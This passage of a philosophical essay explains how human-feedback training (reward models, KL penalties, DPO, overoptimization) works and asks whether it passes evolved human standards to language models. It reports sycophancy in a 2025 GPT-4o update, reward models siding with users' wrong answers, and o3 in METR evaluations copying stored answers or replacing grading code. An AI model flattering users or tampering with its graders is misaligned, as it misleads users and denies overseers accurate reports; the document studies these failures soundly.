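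OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundational value for its models. This is an unusual thing for a designer to intend, because it leaves most of the content of a model's goals to other people. The sea otter's learning mechanism has a similar relational function, which leaves what the pup will eat up to its mother. OpenAI's models are supposed to help users with what they are trying to do, and each user decides whether that is a tax return or a poem. So even if a designer's intention did fix a model's goal, the designer need not have thought of that goal.

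The Spec also ranks the people whose intentions may conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, application developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits. If a railway company builds an assistant that may discuss only tickets, and a passenger asks it for a poem, the railway's instruction comes first. Dennett's drinks machine had no such ranking, so his account would not settle who was right if its American maker and its Panamanian owner disagreed about what it was for.

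A ranking doesn't help where the values themselves conflict, for instance when honesty would hurt someone the model is supposed to care for. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the Spec's new examples avoid such cases. He explains that several considerations favour the same answer in these examples, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. In those cases, either OpenAI has views it hasn't written down or there is no fact about what it meant.

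凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the newly published Spec. The models therefore fall short of the company's present standard. But on Millikan's theory a thing takes its derived function from the intention that produced it, and OpenAI had trained these models before it published the revision. Where the Spec's requirements are new, they apply to these models much as the Panamanian owner's wishes apply to an American coin device. OpenAI is looking for training methods that would lead models to absorb the principles. Such methods have to turn the company's written intention into feedback that changes a network, often through a reward model trained on people's judgements.

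## How human feedback training turns judgements into a reward signal

The chess program's engineers could write its reward function as a table with three entries. Nobody can write such a table for a helpful answer or a graceful backflip, but people can usually say which of two attempts is better. Training on human feedback builds a reward function from these comparisons.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that human judgements can be used to train fairly complex behaviour. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the one "in which better things happen". One network learned to predict their choices. Its predictions then served as the reward for a second network, which controlled the robot or played the game. A simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another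 from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

The instructions determined which behaviour counted as better. For the racing game Enduro, the usual instructions favoured passing as many cars as possible. Another version favoured staying level with the other cars, which made passing them a mistake. A program trained on comparisons made under that version stayed almost exactly level with the other cars for much of the game.

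OpenAI used the same idea for InstructGPT, the language model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The process had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the resulting model's answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
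3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

Nobody rated the answers in the third step. The contractors' rankings affected it only through the reward model's scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It predicts how likely a rater is to prefer answer A to answer B from the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

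P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The odds that a rater prefers A to B are exp(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score, so equal scores give a probability of one half. If 75% of raters prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1, and the fitted scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1.10 and 0 give the same probability as 6.10 and 5.

Training finds this difference by adjusting the scores after each comparison. If the reward model currently gives A a probability P of being preferred, a vote for A increases the difference in proportion to 1 − P, and a vote for B decreases it in proportion to P. With three votes for A to every vote for B, these adjustments balance when 3(1 − P) = P, so P = 0.75.

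Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess ratings. If we ignore draws, a player expected to win 75% of her games against an opponent is rated about 191 points higher.

A single scale also yields predictions about pairs that nobody compared. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the two gaps add up to 2.20, and the formula predicts that 90% prefer A to C. Real groups don't always fit these predictions. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

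The scores also don't record why raters disagree. A 75% vote for A could mean that every rater found the choice close, or that three quarters loved A and the rest found it offensive. The size of the gap between scores also depends on how often raters are assumed to answer at random. Christiano and colleagues assumed 10% of the time. A 75% vote then implies that about 78% of the non-random answers favoured A, and the gap rises from 1.10 to 1.25.

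### Training against the scores

In the third step, the language model learns to write answers that score well without moving too far from where it started. It maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this step. The second term penalizes drift, and β sets its strength. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned from answers like those the starting model writes, and its scores may be unreliable for very different ones. InstructGPT's training also included some ordinary text prediction, because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at certain standard tests.

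Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution to this problem, which in the notation above is

new π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, and A scores 1.10 more because 75% of raters prefer it. The result depends heavily on the penalty:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | A's odds increase by a factor of | How often the trained model gives A |
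|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | More than 99.9% |

With a strong penalty, the model still usually gives B, the answer most raters liked less, because it usually gave B before this training. With a weak penalty, it almost never gives B, even though a quarter of raters preferred that answer. The engineers decide which of these models to build when they choose β, the strength of the penalty, because the raters' judgements don't determine that choice.

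Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the same solution in reverse, to write the score in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's. Engineers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In the example with β equal to 1, training would triple A's odds from 1:4 to 3:4, which again gives a probability of 43%.

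### Whose judgements go in

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The contractors had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

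Ouyang and colleagues instructed contractors to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these conflicted, contractors labelling the training data put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they described as what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned priorities that its designers didn't fully share.

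The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices between two answers. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with slightly lower accuracy, 69.6%. So a reward model was about as good at predicting a rater's choice as another rater would have been. But all of these raters worked under similar conditions, so the result doesn't show how well the models would predict other people's choices.

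Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, to save money. The data therefore rarely showed whether a larger group would have split 75 to 25 or all agreed. The reward model had to estimate this from similar comparisons.

The final model's answers reflected much of what the contractors wanted. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GPT-3's own.

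Turning judgements into a reward signal distorted some of them. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to score hedged answers highly in general. If so, a sensible instruction may have led to hedging even on questions that the contractors thought had clear answers.

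### When training pushes too hard

A reward model can be fairly accurate on ordinary answers and still fail once training searches for the answers it scores highest. Measuring this with human raters would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

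One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Here the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(a − bd)

In this formula, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score is 0.75 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1 at a distance of 2, and falls to 0 at a distance of 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

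Random errors in the scores explain only part of this. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. Choosing answers by score would bring half the gain that the scores predict, but more optimisation would never lower true quality on average. Because the gold score did fall, either the errors were of a different kind or something else went wrong.

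One possible cause is that the reward model has learned only part of the task. Christiano and colleagues sometimes saw this in Pong, a simple tennis game, when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The program learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training helps because raters can reject strange behaviour when it appears.

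In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model from going as far past the peak, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found nearly the same curve for DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of people's.

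More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. Once the data are the limit, doubling the gain requires ln M to become four times as large. Someone who began with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so that judging one answer reveals nothing about another, which is unrealistic. But the formula also fitted experiments with real language models and up to 300,000 comparisons very closely. It suggests that engineers should allow more drift only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows.

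### What reward models score highly

Researchers can also examine reward models directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten of them the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded their scores for every word and word fragment in their vocabularies. Of two models from the same developer, one scored versions of "love" highest and the other "freedom". The first gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" in the second model. The researchers suspect that such words appear disproportionately often in the answers that raters reject as unsafe. If so, raters who objected to abuse may have trained the model to give low scores to any mention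 of the groups it targets.

The difference between "love" and "freedom" seems to come from the language models used to build the reward models. Engineers normally build a reward model by adapting a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Christian and colleagues (2026) found that reward models based on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, while those based on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement. The original language models differed in the same way before any training on preferences.

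To rule out other causes, the researchers trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical comparisons with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and that wasn't enough when they compared either model with one based on Qwen, a third family. The starting model therefore affects the result in two ways. The drift penalty keeps the trained model close to it, and the reward model's scores carry some of its leanings.

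Other biases concern how an answer sounds. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They found several problems:

- **Length.** An older model favoured long answers to school maths problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, went too far and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.
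- **Confidence.** When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. This is the opposite of the fault that Ouyang and colleagues suspected in InstructGPT.
- **Agreement with the user.** The researchers took questions that each model could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63% of the time.

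Fein and colleagues reduced the first two biases by finding the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to length or uncertainty and removing it. This did not work for agreement. Any change that made the models less likely to agree with a mistaken user also made them less likely to agree with a correct one, or had other drawbacks. A reward model can't simply ignore agreement, because agreeing with people is often right.

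The biases may also be connected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that a model trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers also becomes more flattering, and that one trained to exploit its bias toward flattery also writes longer answers. It adds that some of the link between length and reward is legitimate, because longer answers can contain more information. Removing the link entirely would therefore remove some of the raters' real preferences.

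### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

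This was OpenAI's early assessment, and it didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the update's other changes, which involved ChatGPT's memory of users and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. But the explanation fits the finding that reward models often favour agreement even without thumbs-up data.

The tests before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway. If people enjoy being flattered, asking them whether they like the new model will not reveal the flattery, because the test measures the same approval that training rewarded.

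OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan is honestly reporting that he liked the answer. He may judge it differently once he has lost his savings, but by then the training has already used his rating. The training passed on a real human judgement, though not the one that OpenAI wanted or that the user would have made later. OpenAI's published guidance already discouraged flattery, so the reward did not match the company's written intention.

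### Rewards from other models and from automatic checks

Engineers can also use another AI model as the judge. They show it two answers, often with written principles or a description of a good answer, and ask which is better. Its choices can then train a reward model just as a contractor's would. This is much cheaper than hiring people, and people still influence the result through the principles and the judgements that went into training the judge. But the judge's errors can also pass into the new model. If it favours confident answers, for example, it may reward confidence many thousands of times without anyone noticing. In Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied all 300,000 comparisons in place of human raters.

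Some answers don't need a judge, because a program can check them. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, much like the chess program's table. Reward models are a poor substitute for these checks. When Fein and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, the chosen answer was correct only 62.1% of the time on average, whereas a program with the solutions would have rejected any wrong final answer.

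People still choose the problems and write the tests, and a test covers only what its author thought of. In METR's evaluations, o3 exploited such gaps by copying a stored answer or replacing the code that graded its work. Engineers also can't write an automatic check for whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so they need another source of reward for much of what people ask language models to do.

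It is hard to say how much current training depends on people, other models and automatic checks. In its 2025 account, OpenAI says its reward signals are based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published guidance, and whether users like them. It says that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but it doesn't give the weights or say which source each signal comes from. Even the first stage of training, in which the model imitates good answers, used examples from both people and existing models.

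Counting human judgements wouldn't settle the matter either. InstructGPT's reward model learned from people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts and could then score any number of new answers without further human help. So people supplied none of the rewards in the final step directly, but every score depended on their earlier rankings.

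## Whether human feedback carries evolved standards into machines

The chess program learned from a table of three scores, so it is easy to say, as step 5 does, that it has nothing evolved to draw on. A language model like InstructGPT is a harder case. Its reward came from people's judgements, and evolution shaped those people's reward systems. Someone could therefore accept the evolved-source claim about human desires and still reject step 5, because training on human feedback might pass the evolved standard on to the machine:

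1. Evolved reward systems shape what raters want.
2. The raters' approvals express what they want.
3. Training keeps whatever helps a reward model match those approvals.
4. Further training keeps whatever raises the language model's score from the reward model.

If functions can pass along this chain, the language model's goals have the same ultimate source as the player's desire to win at chess. We'll call this the transmission argument.

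### Testing the links

Defenders of the evolved-source claim can hardly object to the first link, since it applies their own view to raters. The second link is weaker because raters are doing a job and following instructions. OpenAI's contractors, for example, put helpfulness first because the researchers had told them to. A contractor who finds limericks childish may still rank the best limerick first because she wants to do the job properly and get paid, not because she wants limericks. That desire may have an evolved standard like any other, but the company decided what she should rank highly.

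Even without instructions, people can also approve of answers that don't give them what they want, as did some of the users who liked GPT-4o's flattery. Suppose a man describes a mushroom he has picked and asks whether he can eat it. He gives a thumbs-up to a confident "yes" and a thumbs-down to a warning, though he wants a meal that won't poison him. His approval is an early estimate, like the pleasure of a sweet taste in Dayan's model, except that nothing later corrects it.

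So the model's answers could have either of two functions:

| What the answers are for | The model calls a poisonous mushroom safe, and he approves | The model warns him, and he disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Winning approval | Success | Failure |
| Serving the want behind the approval | Failure | Success |

If learning creates functions, the first row is better supported. When approval and what people want agree, either could explain why training kept a tendency, but training follows approval when they disagree. The heart's function is pumping rather than thumping because pumping is the effect that made the difference, and by the same reasoning approval is the effect that made the difference in training. The fourth link has the same weakness, since Gao and colleagues found that heavy training can raise the reward model's scores while quality falls.

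Human learning has gaps like this too. Sweets rewarded the player whether or not she needed the sugar. A machine trained on feedback could therefore still have a standard despite the gaps, though that standard can differ from the one at the beginning of the chain.

### What raters contribute

Even if every link held, it isn't clear that the raters' own functions would pass to the model. On Millikan's theory, a product inherits functions from the mechanism that produced it. The company produces the model, using a training procedure whose function is, roughly, to make a model whose answers people approve of. A contractor who ranks four answers doesn't produce the model, and needn't know what will happen to her rankings. The raters' choices fill in the details, much as a brown log determines which colour a chameleon's skin should be, though the skin doesn't inherit its function from the log.

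Raters, unlike logs, have desires, so the sea otter is a closer comparison. A pup learns to eat urchins because its mother eats them, but its new taste gets its function from the pup's own learning mechanism, not from the mother's. The same is true of the player and her aunt. If Millikan is right, teachers generally supply content, while something in or around the learner supplies the standard, so the transmission argument mistakes a source of content for a source of functions.

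The language model also traces back to evolution through its makers' intentions, but so does the chess program. If this ancestry were enough to give a machine goals like ours, human feedback would make no difference. If it isn't enough, a defender of the transmission argument has to explain why it becomes enough when the company collects feedback from forty contractors.

Human feedback teaches models things that no engineer could have written down, such as which letters of condolence are tactful. This is a large part of what people want from these models, but it doesn't show that the standard itself came from the raters.

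### A child who learns from approval

A critic can object that a reward model is only a record of human standards, like the answer key to an exam. Pupils pass or fail by the key, but the key is wrong if it doesn't match what the examiner thinks. Similarly, a reward model that gives low scores to any mention of a minority group has probably misrecorded what the raters objected to. On this view, the standard belongs to the raters, and the language model merely fits a copy of it.

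But children's desires also depend on other people's approval. Suppose a girl learns to share her toys because her parents smile when she does. At first she may share only to please them, but later she minds unfairness even when nobody is watching. Her parents learned their own idea of fairness from somebody else, so their smiles partly reflect other people's standards. Yet we don't usually conclude that her wish to be fair belongs to her parents or grandparents. If approval can give her a standard of her own, we can't conclude that a machine's standard is borrowed just because the machine learned it from approval.

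One reply is that the girl's own reward system makes approval matter to her. Rigoli counts social motives among the innate rewards, so a smile may reward her because of the brain she was born with. A score changes a language model only because engineers run a procedure that adjusts the model. The girl also learns from things other than approval. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, gives the example of a child learning the word "hot", who is corrected by a burn rather than by somebody's opinion of how she uses the word.

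As the burn shows, people learn from more than approval. A boy whose parents praise him for clearing his plate will still stop when he feels sick. Hunger, pain and boredom sometimes override the wants he learned from approval. A model that learns only from approval has nothing comparable to limit its flattery. However, this is a difference in how many kinds of feedback the learner gets, and engineers can add more. Some human standards are also taught through disapproval alone. For example, a child who holds her fork in the wrong hand suffers no other consequence.

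The other part of the rejoinder, about the girl's own reward system, explains why she learns from smiles but not what she learns from them. A liking for approval may lead a child to want to win if her family admires winners, or to want to avoid showing off if her family dislikes it. The inborn motive is the same in both cases, but what counts as success depends on the adults. To get from this rejoinder to step 5, a defender must also assume that a standard belongs to a learner only if the learner's own evolved mechanism made the feedback matter. The child's case doesn't supply this premise, which is close to what step 5 was meant to establish.

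### An argument that feedback ties a model to the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make a more careful argument about what feedback can do. They ask whether a language model's internal states are about anything besides text, regardless of how people interpret them. They adapt a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering in their place. The castaways may never notice, yet it seems wrong to say that the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts. Language models seem to be in the same position.

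The final published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about the thing through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is the easier one to meet. People write about the world they live in, so their writing carries information about it, and a model trained on that writing picks up some of that information. The model's connection to the world is indirect, but so are many of ours. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

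The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it can succeed at that whatever the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that feedback changes this. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one. Training then makes truthful answers more likely and strengthens the internal states that help to produce them. Suppose one of these states carries information about a mountain's height, and training strengthened it because that information made the answers more truthful. The state then has the function of carrying that information, and if the model later gets the height wrong, the state has misrepresented the mountain. The model needn't be reliable, since a state can have a function and often fail to perform it.

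They extend the argument to helpfulness and harmlessness, because whether advice helps or harms someone also depends on more than words. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further, concluding that feedback can make truth part of the standard for a model's internal states, and that those states can become beliefs as a result.

Grindrod, one of their critics, finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training would decide whether a model's states are about anything, since models owe most of their impressive abilities to the earlier stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has little to do with whether its states have content. Simple animals can have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive results without them. The reply answers the objection, but their view has another odd consequence. A model that received no feedback could,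 by an extraordinary coincidence, end up with exactly the same connections as one that did. The two would answer every question alike, yet Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the states that get their content from feedback in one model would lack that content in the other. Anyone who found the historical verdict on Swampman hard to believe will find this hard to believe too.

### Truth or what raters believe

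The judges in the simplified example always recognise the truth, but real raters can only report what they think is true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning therefore directs a model's representations towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings, not towards the world. If every rater thinks that bats are blind, training favours the answer that they are. The state behind this answer is false if it is supposed to carry information about bats, but accurate if it is supposed to carry information about what raters believe.

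The mushroom problem arises here too, but with facts in place of wants. Both the facts and the raters' beliefs predict which answers training will favour when the raters are right, but only their beliefs do when they are wrong. So the selected-effects theory seems to favour the raters' beliefs over the facts. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, suggests a third candidate, a class of appropriate text that the model's makers construct.

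Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the company collects raters' beliefs because they are usually true, so the states are ultimately for tracking the truth. But this answer takes the standard from the company's intention, and their argument was supposed to get it from the training. They would do better to point out that the facts affect the score when a rater looks up bats before answering, but not when she relies on memory, unless her memory happens to be right. The tie to the world would then be a matter of degree, and they do limit their claim to subjects where the training emphasised accuracy.

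Cojocariu thinks more careful raters wouldn't help. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the animal whose signals can be wrong also suffers when they are. With a language model, the raters are in contact with the world, but training changes the model. A rater gives it a number that reflects her judgement of a text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's history of selection gets its connection to the world from the raters.

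He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon change how they use the word "outside", because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for some fresh air. The example shows that such a model can fall out of date in a way that people living on Mars would not, but it doesn't show that the model's states are about nothing. We call the advice dangerous because we take it to be about going outside, and a settler who gave it from habit on the first day would be making the same mistake.

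A different response is to base functions on use instead of training. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function, whatever it learned from. Its internal parts also have functions if they contribute to this, even if nobody knows they exist. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. On this account, forming those plates was the minerals' function even though the Romans did not know about it. The wrong answer about bats is then a failure because users want the truth. The account gives the verdict most people would expect, and it suits researchers who look inside a model to find out why it fails at what they use it for. But the standard would change with the use, as it did for the drinks machine in Panama, so the account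 would not show that the machine has a standard of its own.

### From facts to goals

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models have minds or understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the kind of grounding they describe achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. It matters to the evolved-source claim because it would show that a machine's internal states can have content without the machine having an evolved reward system of its own. But a state can be about uranium without being a desire for uranium. Its content tells us how the model takes things to be, not what the model is trying to bring about.

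*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, systems that use a language model to act and that store representations in ordinary English, can have desires on many accounts of desire. One exception is an account that requires a machine's inner workings to resemble a human's. This argument depends on what the stored sentences do in the system, so it would hold even if the raters had passed on no evolved standards. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* is more hesitant. It finds the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have stable dispositions to act, which are usually part of having a desire.

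Feedback could still help turn a represented state of affairs into a goal. Suppose a model can represent a user's program running without errors, and training rewards it, over many steps, for getting programs to run. On Butlin's account the model then has a goal, although the goal might be the reward rather than the working program. In a blog post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of such systems may also be partly "alien". Even though people wrote the text it was trained on, a model may categorise things in whatever way helped it predict that text or earn reward. If so, the model might acquire the raters' wants in a form that none of them would recognise.

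### Human writing as a second channel

Before raters see any of its answers, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This writing includes love letters, complaints and accounts of chess matches, and it reflects the desires of the people who wrote it. Perhaps the model picks up evolved standards from this writing, and feedback only adjusts them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that learning to predict text can tie a model's states to something beyond the text, at least in limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without being told the rules or shown a board. Researchers found internal patterns that encoded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces, or held one of the opponent's. When they altered these patterns to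 switch a piece from one player to the other, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Many sequences of moves can lead to similar positions, so tracking the board is more efficient than memorising sequences.

A model might track people's wants for the same reason. If a character in a story has crossed a desert, a model that represents her as thirsty will better predict what she asks for. But training favours this representation because it helps to predict the story, not because it helps anyone relieve thirst. The same model also has to predict a detective who wants to catch a murderer and the murderer who wants to escape. Human writing expresses a vast range of wants, many of them incompatible, and learning to predict the writing doesn't make any of them the model's own.

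Feedback can then favour some of these wants over others. The two stages roughly match Schroeder's account of desire in people, where concepts determine what a thought is about and a connection to reward makes it a desire. Their roles overlap, though, because earlier training also leaves leanings, as seen in the reward models built on Gemma and Llama. Evolution can't easily explain why the Gemma and Llama models differed, since the people who wrote the training texts all belong to one species.

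Some philosophers doubt that writing connects a model to the world. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects the idea that a model's use of a name continues the chain of human uses in its training data, and appeals to the intentions of the model's designers instead. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that people can freely alter the texts, the ratings and the prompts, so nothing guarantees that the model tracks the facts. That is true, but a child whose schoolbooks were filled with lies about Napoleon would still have beliefs about him, though false ones.

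### Rewards that come from automatic checks

If the transmission argument is right, models that learn mainly from automatic checks, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, should pick up less of an evolved standard, because few human approvals enter their reward. Whatever they do pick up would have to come from human writing and from the people who chose the problems and wrote the tests. The chess program is the extreme case, since it learned without human games or human ratings.

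Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument suggests almost the opposite. A model that learns from tests can have states more firmly tied to the facts than one that learns from ratings, because a test depends on what a program does when it runs, while a rater may prefer a program because it looks right. Tests can still miss things, and o3 learned to exploit some of the gaps, but their feedback doesn't depend on what a person believes about each answer.

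Robots show the same contrast. In the SayCan system, a language model divides a spoken request into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that having a body adds nothing to what this model's states are about. More recent systems are trained on images, instructions and movements together, and this training keeps internal states that help the robot do its task. This also weakens Cojocariu's complaint that training selects only for text that people like. He would still deny that such a robot is in touch with the world as an animal is, because he thinks this takes a series of individual encounters that matter to the creature, not training on large batches of data.

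The transmission argument therefore oddly implies that a model that learned to write soothing letters from thousands of human ratings would have a better claim to a standard of success than one that learned to prove theorems from a proof checker. Yet an invalid proof is a clearer failure than a letter somebody disliked, even if the checker's rules have no connection with anything evolution favoured.
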